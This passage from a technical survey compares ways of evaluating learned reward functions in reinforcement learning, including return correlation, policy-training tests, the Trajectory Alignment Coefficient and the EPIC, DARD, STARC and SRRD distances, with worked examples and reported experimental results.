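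Researchers usually measure the average error on a test set, but the guarantee depends on the largest error anywhere. Skalse and colleagues point out that a test set shows how accurate the learned reward is only on similar data, while training an agent on that reward moves the agent's behaviour away from that data. Because the agent maximises the learned reward, it seeks out the steps where that reward is highest, including those where it is highest by mistake.

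### Correlating returns

Since an agent maximises its return, researchers have also compared reward functions by their returns instead of by single rewards. They use scatter plots in which each point is a trajectory and its coordinates are its returns under the two reward functions. If the points lie on a rising straight line, both functions rank those trajectories in the same order, and the gaps between returns are proportional. The correlation of the returns summarises the plot in one number.

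The table gives the returns of six trajectories in the two-state world.

| Start | What the agent does | R | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | Stays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State 1 | Goes to 2 and stays there | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| State 1 | Keeps alternating | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| State 2 | Stays | 2 | −4 | 1.2 |
| State 2 | Goes to 1 and stays there | 0 | −6 | 0.5 |
| State 2 | Keeps alternating | 0.67 | −5.33 | 1.33 |

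From state 1, returns under X are the same as under R. From state 2, they are all lower by 6, the potential of that state. The correlation between returns under X and R is therefore perfect within each start state. Across all six trajectories, it falls to 0.38, while the correlation for Y is 0.79.

Gleave and colleagues encountered this problem with an agent that accelerates left or right along a line to reach the middle. One reward function rewarded the agent for being close to the middle, and the other added shaping for progress. With a random starting position, the comparison gave these equivalent rewards a distance of 0.56, where 0 means perfect correlation and 1 means perfect negative correlation. That distance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37.

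Shaping can push the correlation between the returns of any two rewards to almost any value. If both rewards are shaped with a potential that is enormous in one of two starting states, the starting state determines nearly all the variation in both returns, so the correlation approaches 1. If the two potentials have opposite signs, it approaches −1.

Comparing only trajectories that start in the same state fixes this. If episodes end, they also need to end in the same state, or the potential has to be zero wherever they end. Shaping and positive scaling then leave the correlation of returns unchanged, as they should. A constant shift changes it when episodes differ in length, but does not change the correlation of single rewards.

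The comparison still depends on the choice of trajectories. To show how much, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage for a maze in which the agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall from the agent, where it is higher than at the goal. An expert has no reason to go there, and an agent that moves at random rarely gets that far.

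On random trajectories, the returns under Mirage and the true reward had a correlation of 0.998. On expert trajectories it was indistinguishable from 1. Even on a mixture of the two, which visited the spot more often, it was 0.94. Yet agents trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. (These correlations are again converted from the published distances.)

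### Training a policy on the learned reward

The most common test of a learned reward is to train an agent on it and observe the agent's behaviour, and this revealed the problem with Mirage. None of the passive comparisons could be relied on to do so, because they check the reward on trajectories chosen beforehand, whereas an agent in training searches for high reward. Shaping and scaling also affect the test's result only as far as they change the agent's behaviour.

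Its weakness is that the result depends on the training as well as the reward. A good reward fails the test if the algorithm can't find the optimal behaviour. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, list unstable optimisation, badly chosen settings and chance among the reasons this happens. An equivalent reward can also be harder to learn from than the original, as the kitchen reward was for the robot in the flat.

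In their maze experiment, Gleave and colleagues moved the wall and trained new agents, with nine runs for each reward. Agents trained on a reward learned from comparisons had an average true return of −5.0 in the new maze, while agents trained on the true reward averaged −6.6. No reward can specify the true objective better than the true reward does, so the difference must have come from the training.

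Bad rewards can also pass the test. On a grid where moves never slip, an agent trained on the Cliff reward behaves optimally under the Path reward. The test checks only the best behaviour in one environment, so it can't detect a reward that ranks the other behaviours wrongly or one that leads to the wrong behaviour when the dynamics change.

Judging a learned reward by the policy trained alongside it can also mislead. Adversarial IRL trains the two together. In the original maze, the policies from two versions of this method scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as training on the true reward. When Gleave and colleagues used the finished rewards to train new agents from scratch, the scores were −27.3 and −30.7. They explain that the rewards were reasonable for the steps the original policies took but useless for the steps a beginner takes.

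Testing rewards by training agents also takes a lot of compute, because each candidate reward needs its own training runs. Muslimani and colleagues note that designers who repeatedly adjust a reward until the trained agent looks right can end up with one that suits a particular algorithm and few others.

### Removing shaping before plotting

A failed training run shows that something is wrong without showing where. Plotting the reward could help locate the problem, but shaping makes the plot hard to read. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* therefore searches for the potential shaping that makes the reward simplest, then plots the result.

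The paper uses two measures of simplicity. One is the average absolute size of the reward, which is low when most rewards are near zero. The other is the average change in reward from one step to the next, which is low when the reward varies smoothly over time. Some versions take logarithms, which made little difference. The search does not change the reward's scale, because a plot can show rewards of any size.

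In the two-state world, the simplest version of both R and X under the first measure is (−⅔, 0, 0, ⅔), in the order of the table of rewards, so a reader can see that they are equivalent. Several versions of Y tie for simplest, including (−0.83, 0, 0, −0.07). Moving earns nothing in any of these, so staying in state 2 beats alternating only if the last number is positive, as it is for R and X but not for Y. The simplest version of R differs from R, though, because the method finds a reward that is equivalent to the learned one and easy to read, which may not be the form the designer had in mind.

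On a ten-by-ten grid, the researchers disguised a reward of 1 at a goal with shaping based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, or random numbers. Each time, the method recovered a reward close to the original. It also recovered a reward for following a diagonal path.

Rewards learned from comparisons or by adversarial IRL remained hard to read after the same treatment. The paper takes this as evidence that they differed from the true reward by more than shaping, which seems right, since the method worked well when shaping was the only difference. The remaining noise could still be harmless in a particular environment. It doesn't change the optimal policy if it is small compared with the gap in value between the best actions and the others, but a heatmap doesn't show that gap.

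Larger environments have too many steps to plot them all. For mountain car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the paper plots the reward over time along an expert's trajectories. Preprocessing made these curves much simpler. Such a plot would not reveal the problem with a reward like Mirage, because the expert never goes near the mirage.

### Ranking trajectories

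Most of these checks need the true reward, which is exactly what's missing outside a benchmark. A person may still be able to say which of two trajectories is better. Muslimani and colleagues proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward agrees with such judgements. It compares the person's preference in each pair with the order of the two returns, and equals

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

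where P is the number of pairs on which the two agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts the pairs that are tied only under the reward, and Y₀ those tied only for the person. Perfect agreement gives 1 and complete reversal gives −1.

In the paper's example, a car can drive safely for a return of 10, stay parked for 0 or crash for −50. A fourth option is a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of driving safely and a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The lottery's expected return is 4, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward, but most people would rather stay parked. Their ranking matches the reward's on the other five pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

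Potential shaping is guaranteed to leave the coefficient unchanged only if the trajectories in each pair share a starting state, or the same distribution over starting states. Muslimani and colleagues prove this for tasks that never end. Suppose the person ranks the six trajectories of the two-state world by R. If we compare only trajectories with the same start, X scores 1 and Y scores 0.33. If we compare all six with each other, both score 0.50, so the coefficient doesn't distinguish the equivalent reward from the wrong one.

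The 11 participants in the food-and-water study chose the better reward function 93 per cent of the time when they saw each function's coefficient, compared with 65 per cent when they didn't. A short list of trajectories was enough for this purpose, since scores based on 12 well-chosen trajectories agreed closely with scores based on 1,200.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, then had 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a spacecraft in a simulator. All of them could see each trajectory's return under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six practitioners' rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The difference is only just statistically significant. The second group's mean has a standard error of 20 percentage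 points, which is what one complete success and four complete failures would produce.

Wang and colleagues are more critical, concluding that comparing pairs is too coarse to separate a good reward from a mediocre one. They used the coefficient to score five rewards for a task in which an agent fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a goal. Four scored a perfect 1: the true reward, a shaped version, and two versions with a small or a large bonus for visiting an irrelevant square. The large bonus was enough to divert an agent substantially.

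The choice of pairs is probably the larger cause. All the trajectories came from a fully trained agent and a half-trained one, and both had learned from the true reward, which gave no incentive to seek out the irrelevant square. For this reason, Muslimani and colleagues recommend varied trajectories, which they generate with agents trained on different rewards.

The fifth reward was a positive constant and scored −1, even though a constant contains no information. Episodes in this task end at the goal, so the slower agent in every pair collects more reward. A negative constant would presumably have scored 1.

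Wang and colleagues' alternative checks whether a candidate reward ranks a series of policies in order of improvement. The first policy imitates the worse trajectories, and each later one improves on the last, moving towards the expert using Q-values estimated from the better trajectories. On the key-and-door task, the true and shaped rewards both scored 0.98, and the small and large bonuses reduced the score to 0.64 and 0.48. This is a clear improvement on the same data, but it depends on a good estimate of the expert's Q-function, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score is reassuring only within the range of the trajectories supplied.

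The coefficient has nevertheless become a common measure in 2026. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use it as their main measure in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* because training agents on their tasks takes too much computation. One task, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, lasts 5,760 steps. They compute the coefficient from 500 trajectories that share a starting state, so shaping doesn't distort it. On one version of the insulin task, a reward that a language model wrote from a realistic description scored 0.27. Their own method, which has a language model compare imagined trajectories using the same description, scored 0.85.

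They argue that ranking all trajectories tells us more than the performance of one trained policy, which is true for behaviour that the policy never shows. But the 500 trajectories come from an agent at various stages of training on the true reward. They may not include behaviour that an agent trained on the learned reward would discover, so a mirage could go unnoticed. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) report the coefficient and also train agents on the learned rewards. Using both checks leaves fewer gaps than using either alone.

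The coefficient can conflict with measures based on single steps. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) learned rewards for simulated robots and reported both the coefficient and the rank correlation between learned and true rewards in individual states.

| Task | Rank correlation in individual states | Trajectory Alignment Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.945 | 0.856 |
| Cheetah | 0.710 | 0.898 |
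| Closing a drawer | 0.520 | 0.347 |

The reward for Hopper looks better state by state, and the one for Cheetah looks better over whole trajectories. Shaping could produce this reversal, since it lowers the state-by-state measure and need not affect the trajectory measure. Errors that average out over an episode could also produce it. The trajectory measure is more relevant for training an agent.

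Rankings also discard the size of the gaps between returns, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. In the gamble with a prize of 11 or 9, the three outcomes rank the same way with either prize, so the rank correlation between the two versions is 1, but the gamble is only worth taking when the prize is 11. The gaps don't matter when every action has a certain outcome, because the best choice is then simply the best trajectory from a given start, or when a developer only picks the highest-scoring of several responses.

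Training on the coefficient has the same limitation. Muslimani, Du and colleagues replace the count of correctly ordered pairs with a smooth approximation that a learning algorithm can maximise. They prove that, with error-free data and in the limit where the approximation becomes exact, the best-scoring rewards are precisely those that order every pair correctly. Both prizes meet this condition unless the data also include comparisons with the gamble itself, which the coefficient allows.

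## Distances that ignore equivalent differences

In the two-state world, the reward X differs from the true reward R only by potential shaping, yet it scored worse than the harmful reward Y on every simple numerical comparison. Since 2020, researchers have designed distances that avoid this mistake. They follow a common recipe:

1. Canonicalise both reward functions, so that shaped versions of the same reward become identical.
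2. Divide each result by its size, so that positive scaling makes no difference.
3. Measure how far apart the two results are.

The resulting distance is a pseudometric, which means it is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality, and can be zero for two reward functions that aren't identical. The triangle inequality is useful when the true reward takes a lot of computation. If a proxy that is easier to compute is within 0.05 of the true reward, a learned reward that is 0.10 from the proxy is at most 0.15 from the true reward.

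### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed the first such distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It replaces the reward for each step by

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')].

Here A is a random action, and S and S' are independent random states with the same distribution. The averages don't depend on the environment's dynamics, so they include transitions that can't happen.

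The table shows what potential shaping adds to each term, where m is the average potential of a random state.

| Term | Effect of shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| γE[R(s', A, S')] | γ²m − γΦ(s') |
| −E[R(s, A, S')] | −γm + Φ(s) |
| −γE[R(S, A, S')] | −γ²m + γm |

The right-hand column adds up to zero, so a reward function and its shaped version have the same canonical form. The canonical form is also equivalent to the original reward function, because the formula applies potential shaping, with each state's average reward as its potential, and then a constant shift.

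In the two-state world, suppose that rewards depend only on where a step starts and ends, and that all states and actions are equally likely. Under X, going from state 1 to state 2 earns 4. The average reward is 2 for steps from state 1, −4 for steps from state 2, and −1 overall. The canonical reward for going from state 1 to state 2 is therefore 4 + ½ × (−4) − 2 − ½ × (−1) = 0.5. The canonical rewards for the other steps are calculated in the same way.

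| Canonical reward | R | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in state 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.51 |
| Go from 1 to 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Go from 2 to 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.06 |
| Stay in state 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the canonical rewards over a chosen set of steps, called the coverage distribution, and converts ρ into the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). This distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. X is at distance 0 from R. Y has a correlation of 0.79 with R, so its distance is 0.33. Canonicalising raised the correlation for X from 0.55 to 1 and barely changed the correlation for Y.

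The formula has to use the right discount factor. The kitchen and doorway rewards are at distance 0 for γ = ½ but 0.18 for γ = ¼, where their optimal policies differ. Rewards at a positive distance can still have the same optimal policy. The kitchen and bonus rewards are 0.29 apart for γ = ½, but the robot should always go to the kitchen under both.

### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits regret. If π_A is optimal for reward R_A and π_B is optimal for R_B, then

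J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16K‖R_A‖ × D/(1 − γ),

where J_A is the expected return under R_A, ‖R_A‖ is the overall size of R_A and D is the EPIC distance. The number K describes how well the coverage distribution matches the two policies. At every time, neither policy may make any step with more than K times the probability that the step has under the coverage distribution. If a policy makes a step that the coverage distribution leaves out, no K is large enough and the guarantee fails.

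The bound is very loose. With uniform coverage of the four steps in the two-state world, K is 4. If the size of R is the root mean square of its rewards, the bound for Y is about 29, but an agent trained on Y loses only 1, and no policy can lose more than 2. The bound falls below 2 only for distances below 0.022, which correspond to correlations above 0.999. It is useful mainly because it shows that regret shrinks to zero along with the distance, under any dynamics that meet the coverage condition.

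Two reward functions can be far apart even when optimising one causes no regret under the other. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the next state is random whatever the agent does, and rewards depend only on states, every policy has the same return, so regret is zero for every pair of such rewards. A distance that ignores the dynamics therefore cannot give a positive lower bound on regret that holds in every environment.

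### Testing EPIC

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with the correlation of returns and with another method of their own, Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC). NPEC searches all scaled and shaped versions of one reward function for the version closest to a second. Because scaling can shrink any reward function almost to zero, NPEC divides the resulting distance by the distance found when the zero reward replaces the first function. Under this definition, scaling or shaping either function doesn't change the result, but swapping the two can. Outside small environments, the search is only approximate.

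In PointMass, the task of accelerating along a line to reach the middle, the EPIC distance between equivalent rewards was less than 0.001. The NPEC distance for one equivalent pair was 0.58, entirely because of errors in the search. The full set of comparisons took 31 hours with NPEC and less than two hours with EPIC, which took 17 seconds at lower precision.

The team then compared learned rewards with the true one in the maze where the agent has to get round a wall. The table shows the EPIC distance for three coverage distributions, made of steps taken by a randomly moving agent, an expert, or a mixture of the two. The last column shows the average true return of agents trained on each reward. Agents trained on the true reward averaged −5.2.

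| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

EPIC clearly separated the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, and the order of the four was the same for every coverage distribution. The distances also predicted which rewards would work in a new maze with the wall moved. They were less useful for choosing between the two good rewards, because the one learned from comparisons was further from the true reward but did better in the new maze, at −5.0 compared with −6.3.

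NPEC depended much more on coverage. With random steps, its estimated distance from the true reward was 96 times as large for the state-only adversarial reward as for the reward learned from comparisons, but only twice as large with expert steps. One of its estimates was 2.7, although the exact distance can't exceed 1.

The Mirage reward is too high only near one spot behind the wall, and EPIC failed to detect this error under two of the three distributions. With random steps, the Mirage reward had a smaller EPIC distance from the true reward than any learned reward did, and with expert steps it was indistinguishable from the true reward. The third distribution, a mixture of random and expert steps, worked because it combined the expert's ability to get round the wall with random moves away from the goal.

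This doesn't make a mixture safe in general, since a spurious peak could lie where neither agent goes. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of all plausible steps. Including impossible steps wastes effort and weakens the guarantee. They also recommend broad distributions for canonicalisation, because an error in the reward for one step affects the canonicalised rewards for other steps. The effect is larger if canonicalisation gives a high probability to the state, action and next state where the error occurs.

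### DARD: canonicalising with steps that can happen

EPIC canonicalises a reward function by averaging its rewards over transitions between pairs of unrelated states. For a home robot, these can include a jump from the bedroom to the kitchen in a single step. A hand-written formula may give a sensible reward for that jump, but a neural network trained only on real movements will give an arbitrary one.

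Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It uses a model of the dynamics to choose the steps:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')].

S' is now a state that can follow s, and S'' is a state that can follow s'. Shaping cancels as before. The potential of s' cancels between the first two terms, the potential of s cancels between the first and third, and the potentials of S' and S'' cancel among the last three. DARD then uses the same correlation distance as EPIC.

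Only the last term is still a problem, because it pairs S' with a successor of s' that may not be reachable from S'. But both states are close to the original step, so the network's output is more likely to be reasonable.

The team tested DARD in two environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, a simulated robot arm has to touch a target. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward, computed over random steps. The first reward listed for each environment is the true reward plus shaping, except that it returns random noise for impossible steps.

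| Environment and reward | DARD | EPIC | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, noise on impossible steps | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls, learned from reward labels | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, learned from comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, noise on impossible steps | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Reacher, learned from reward labels | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, learned from comparisons | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

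In Bouncing Balls, EPIC placed both learned rewards about as far from the true reward as an unrelated reward, although agents trained on them did well. In Reacher, it placed the learned reward that trained poor agents closer to the true reward than the one that trained good agents. DARD ranked the rewards correctly in both environments. But in Reacher, two rewards whose DARD distances differed by only 0.014 produced agents with returns of 82 and 33, so even a correct ranking gives little idea of how much worse one reward is than another.

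Replacing the exact dynamics with a learned model made little difference in most cases. Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD works badly when all the steps available from a state earn nearly the same reward, as in robotics with very short time steps. Small errors in the learned reward then hide the differences that matter. Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in the maze that Gleave and colleagues had used. DARD also assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same when someone uses the reward.

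### STARC: distance zero means the same ranking

EPIC and DARD ignore only differences due to potential shaping and positive scaling. When the dynamics are known, S'-redistribution also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so a distance based on that ranking must ignore it too. Skalse and colleagues define a family of such distances, called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics.

A STARC metric first converts each reward function R to a canonical form c(R). The function c must be linear, change R only by shaping and S'-redistribution, and give two reward functions the same canonical form exactly when they differ only in these ways. The metric then divides each canonical form by its norm, unless the form is zero. This can be any norm, such as the square root of the sum of squares, or the gap between the best and worst expected returns. Finally, the metric measures the distance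 between the results, using either a norm of their difference or a metric that stays within constant factors of such a norm.

The most practical canonicalisation is value-adjusted levelling (VAL). Choose any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and let V be its value function under R. Then

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')],

where S' follows the actual dynamics. Shaping lowers V(s) by Φ(s), which cancels what it adds to the reward, and taking the average over S' removes any redistribution. The right-hand side is the advantage of action a under the policy π. VAL therefore replaces each reward by how much better or worse the action is than what π would do on average.

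In the two-state world, an agent moving at random is equally likely to be in either state next, as EPIC's formula assumes, so VAL gives the same canonical rewards as the earlier table. If we measure size and distance by the square root of the sum of squares, distances range from 0 to 2, and R and Y are 0.65 apart, twice their EPIC distance.

Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions that rank all policies the same way differ only by scaling, shaping and S'-redistribution. The function c removes shaping and redistribution. Because c is linear, scaling a reward multiplies its canonical form by the same number, and the division then removes that number. So the distance between two such reward functions is zero.

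Conversely, if the distance is zero, the two canonical forms are either positive multiples of each other or both zero. Each canonical form ranks policies the same way as its original reward, so the two original rewards also rank policies the same way.

For positive distances, Skalse and colleagues prove an upper and a lower limit on worst-case regret. They call a distance sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

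J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The left-hand side is the true return lost by taking π₂ instead of π₁, and the bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible true returns. A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for some pair of policies, this loss is at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). All STARC metrics are sound and complete.

The robot in the flat shows why this form of regret covers more than optimal policies. Suppose the kitchen reward is the true one, but a user chooses policies by the bonus reward. "Always move" has an expected return of 1 under the bonus reward, as does a policy that always stays in the hall and leaves the kitchen one time in three. Their true returns are −1 and 1, so a user who treats them as equally good may lose 2. This is the worst case for these two rewards, and it is 57 per cent of the range from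 −1 to 2.5. Both rewards have the same optimal policy, so a user who finds it loses nothing.

The soundness proof applies the usual bound for small errors to the standardised rewards. If two standardised rewards are close on every step, a policy that looks better under one can be only slightly worse under the other. Multiplying by the size that was divided out expresses this loss as a share of the true range.

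The proof of completeness uses occupancy measures. In the space of these measures, each reward corresponds to the direction in which its return rises fastest, and a larger STARC distance between two rewards means a larger angle between their directions. When the directions differ, some pairs of policies, like the two in the flat, have equal returns under one reward but not under the other. A larger angle allows a larger difference between their returns under the other reward.

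Any two distances that are both sound and complete stay within constant factors of each other, so Skalse and colleagues think the question of how to measure the distance between rewards is essentially answered. But the constants depend on the environment, and the proofs only show that they exist. A STARC distance of 0.3 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular loss of return, and two STARC metrics can order the same learned rewards differently.

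### Objections to EPIC and DARD, and a defence of ignoring the dynamics

EPIC isn't sound, because its regret bound depends on the size of the rewards rather than on the difference in return between the best and worst policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC can assign a near-zero distance to two rewards that rank policies in opposite orders.

Suppose one reward function is the negative of another, and some action leads to the left or right room with equal chance. If we add a million to both rewards when this action leads to the left room and subtract a million when it leads to the right, its average reward doesn't change under either function, so the two functions still rank policies in opposite orders. But the shared millions dominate the correlation, so the rewards look almost identical.

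EPIC is not complete either, because it can assign a positive distance to two reward functions that give the same rankings under any dynamics. This happens in the example of the robot pressing a button when the rewards of 1 and ½ are swapped.

Skalse and colleagues also object to DARD's canonicalisation. Its last term depends jointly on s and s', so potential shaping can't produce it, and the canonicalised reward may rank policies differently from the original reward. Canonicalising twice can give a different result from canonicalising once. The paper that introduced DARD proves no regret bound.

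They add an example in which DARD gives a positive distance between rewards that differ only on impossible steps. The example includes impossible steps in the final comparison, whereas Wulfe and colleagues compared rewards on steps that an agent had taken. This restriction removes the problem in the example but not in general, since the last term of the formula can still involve impossible steps.

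An advantage of ignoring the dynamics is that the same guarantee can apply in unseen environments. Skalse and colleagues extend the EPIC bound to all pairs of policies and show that a single constant works for every set of dynamics. The loss therefore stays small whenever the EPIC distance is small enough relative to the size of the rewards.

A STARC distance gives no such assurance. The plain and diagonal rewards on the wrap-around grid have a STARC distance of zero on the slippery floor, but on the dry floor the two rewards require an agent to go in opposite directions. EPIC can tell them apart before anyone knows how slippery the floor will be. Skalse and colleagues reply that one can compute a STARC distance with the dynamics of the new environment. That works if those dynamics are known or an agent can collect samples there.

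### A test of 223 measures

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures, which they built by combining different canonicalisations, ways of dividing by size and ways of measuring distance. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and 49,152 pairs of reward functions. Two independently generated rewards are nearly always far apart, so they also created rewards in between. For each pair, they calculated how much return the optimal policy for one reward loses under the other, as a share of the possible range, then averaged the two directions.

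The table gives the correlation between distance and regret, with size and distance measured by the square root of the sum of squares. The last column weights each step by its probability, so impossible steps don't count.

| Canonicalisation | Not divided by size | Divided by size | Divided by size, steps weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.304 | 0.618 | 0.615 |
| EPIC | 0.122 | 0.778 | 0.823 |
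| DARD | 0.125 | 0.782 | 0.831 |
| VAL (a STARC metric) | 0.146 | 0.856 | 0.856 |

Removing scale matters as much as removing shaping. Dividing by size doubles the correlation even without canonicalisation, while canonicalisation without division makes it worse.

VAL was better than EPIC in 40 of the 42 combinations of size and distance. VAL's correlation rose to 0.873 when sums of absolute values replaced sums of squares. The choice of size and distance matters much more for EPIC's canonicalisation, whose correlation fell to 0.052 in the worst combination. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a measure that removes shaping with the same value function as VAL but leaves S'-redistribution in place, so it isn't a STARC metric.

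Part of VAL's lead probably comes from how the rewards were generated. Every possible next state got its own random reward, so much of the variation came from outcomes the agent couldn't choose, and only VAL averages this variation out. Giving less weight to unlikely steps already closes more than half the gap between EPIC and VAL. VAL would have even less to remove if rewards depended mainly on the state and action.

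Larger environments are harder because VAL has to estimate the value function and the averages from samples. A test in Reacher again used a scale where identical rankings should give 0 and opposite ones 2. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped version of it, 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward.

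The estimates are in the right order, but the shaped reward's distance should be 0. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the calculation turns all noise into positive distance. That can't be the whole explanation, since the estimate for the negative reward is too low. Noise that weakens every correlation would explain both errors, because it moves all distances towards 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards. Someone who saw only the figure of 0.90 might reject a good reward, so an estimate like this should be compared with estimates for rewards whose true distances are known.

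### SRRD: comparing rewards from few samples

In practice, an analyst may have only a list of recorded steps and their rewards. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that such a list contains few of the possible steps. A ten-by-ten grid has 100 states, so EPIC's formula involves at least 10,000 combinations of start and end, but an agent that can only move to neighbouring squares can make fewer than 400 different steps.

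If rewards are missing, the averages in EPIC's formula are wrong and some shaping remains. In an experiment with eight states, a constant reward and random potentials of up to 20, the canonical reward should always be zero. It is zero when every step is recorded, but it varies with a standard deviation of 2.84 when a third of the steps are missing and 7.36 when 77 per cent are missing.

Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) uses a longer formula:

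C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₁ is a state that follows s', and S₅ follows S₁. Similarly, S₂ follows s, and S₆ follows S₂. S₃ represents the starting states of all recorded steps, and S₄ the states that follow them. Every potential appears twice with opposite signs, so shaping cancels even if S and S' have different distributions. Most terms use a state and one of its actual successors, and a recording is likely to contain such pairs. The last two terms don't, but they overlap with the recorded steps enough for a rough estimate.

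Nyanhongo and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much shaping can remain, relative to the possible size of the canonical reward. The bound for SRRD is half that for DARD and a third of that for EPIC. The proof assumes that almost no transitions between a state and its actual successors are missing. The comparison favours longer formulas, because the possible size of the canonical reward grows with the number of terms, and SRRD has eight terms while the others have four.

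The experiments give more direct support. On a 20-by-20 grid and in a version of Bouncing Balls, the team sampled steps separately from a reward and from its shaped version, then measured the distance between the two, which should have been zero. Over 200 trials for each comparison, SRRD approached zero with fewer samples than DARD or EPIC. When agents could move only to neighbouring squares, the samples covered less than 10 per cent of all combinations however long the agents ran, and EPIC did hardly better than a correlation without canonicalisation.

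In another experiment, the researchers tried to identify agents from reward functions. They computed the distance from an unlabelled reward function to labelled ones and chose the most common agent among the nearest. The tests covered seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD had the highest accuracy in 23 of the 28 cases. For hand-written rewards in StarCraft II, it was right 76.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 for DARD, 67.4 for EPIC and 65.5 for plain correlation. These results show that SRRD helps identify agents, but not that it predicts how much return an agent would lose by optimising the wrong reward.

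Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of their experiments because VAL needs a value function, which usually takes many rounds of computation. They argue that this defeats the purpose of comparing rewards without learning policies. Skalse and colleagues think VAL needs little computation, because the policy stays fixed and can be one whose values are easy to estimate, such as acting at random. Evaluating a fixed policy avoids the search for good behaviour, but the Reacher test suggests that doing it accurately isn't easy. SRRD's computing time grows faster with the number of samples than EPIC's. Without a direct comparison, it isn't clear whether STARC or SRRD gives better results for the same amount of computation.

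### Which distance for which purpose

These distances suit benchmarks, where the true reward is available. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for evaluating rewards on recorded data because they don't require training a policy.

People can easily expect too much of these distances. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) used EPIC to study methods that revise a reward over several rounds. The revisions didn't bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's own reward, and closeness didn't predict performance. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on a set of robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on simulated moving bodies.

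This result is consistent with the theory, which guarantees good performance only when the distance is very small. A reward can be far from the reference and still lead to the right behaviour, as the bonus reward does in the flat. The comparison also used only steps taken by a competent policy, the kind of coverage that hid the problem with Mirage. Even so, the result shows that a moderate EPIC distance is a poor reason to reject a reward.

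*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders measures by how strict they are. The weakest measures only how much true reward an agent loses by acting optimally for the estimated reward. A stronger one compares the policies of Boltzmann-rational agents under the two rewards, and the strongest compares the rewards or Q-values themselves. The table applies the same idea to the distances above.

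| Purpose | Suitable measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best policy in one environment | True return lost by the learned reward's optimal policy | An optimal policy, or a good approximation |
| Rank all policies in one environment | STARC with VAL | Samples of the dynamics and accurate values |
| Use the reward under unknown dynamics | EPIC | Broad coverage and sensible rewards even for impossible steps |
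| Check a learned reward where the dynamics won't change | DARD | A good model of the dynamics and clear differences between nearby steps |
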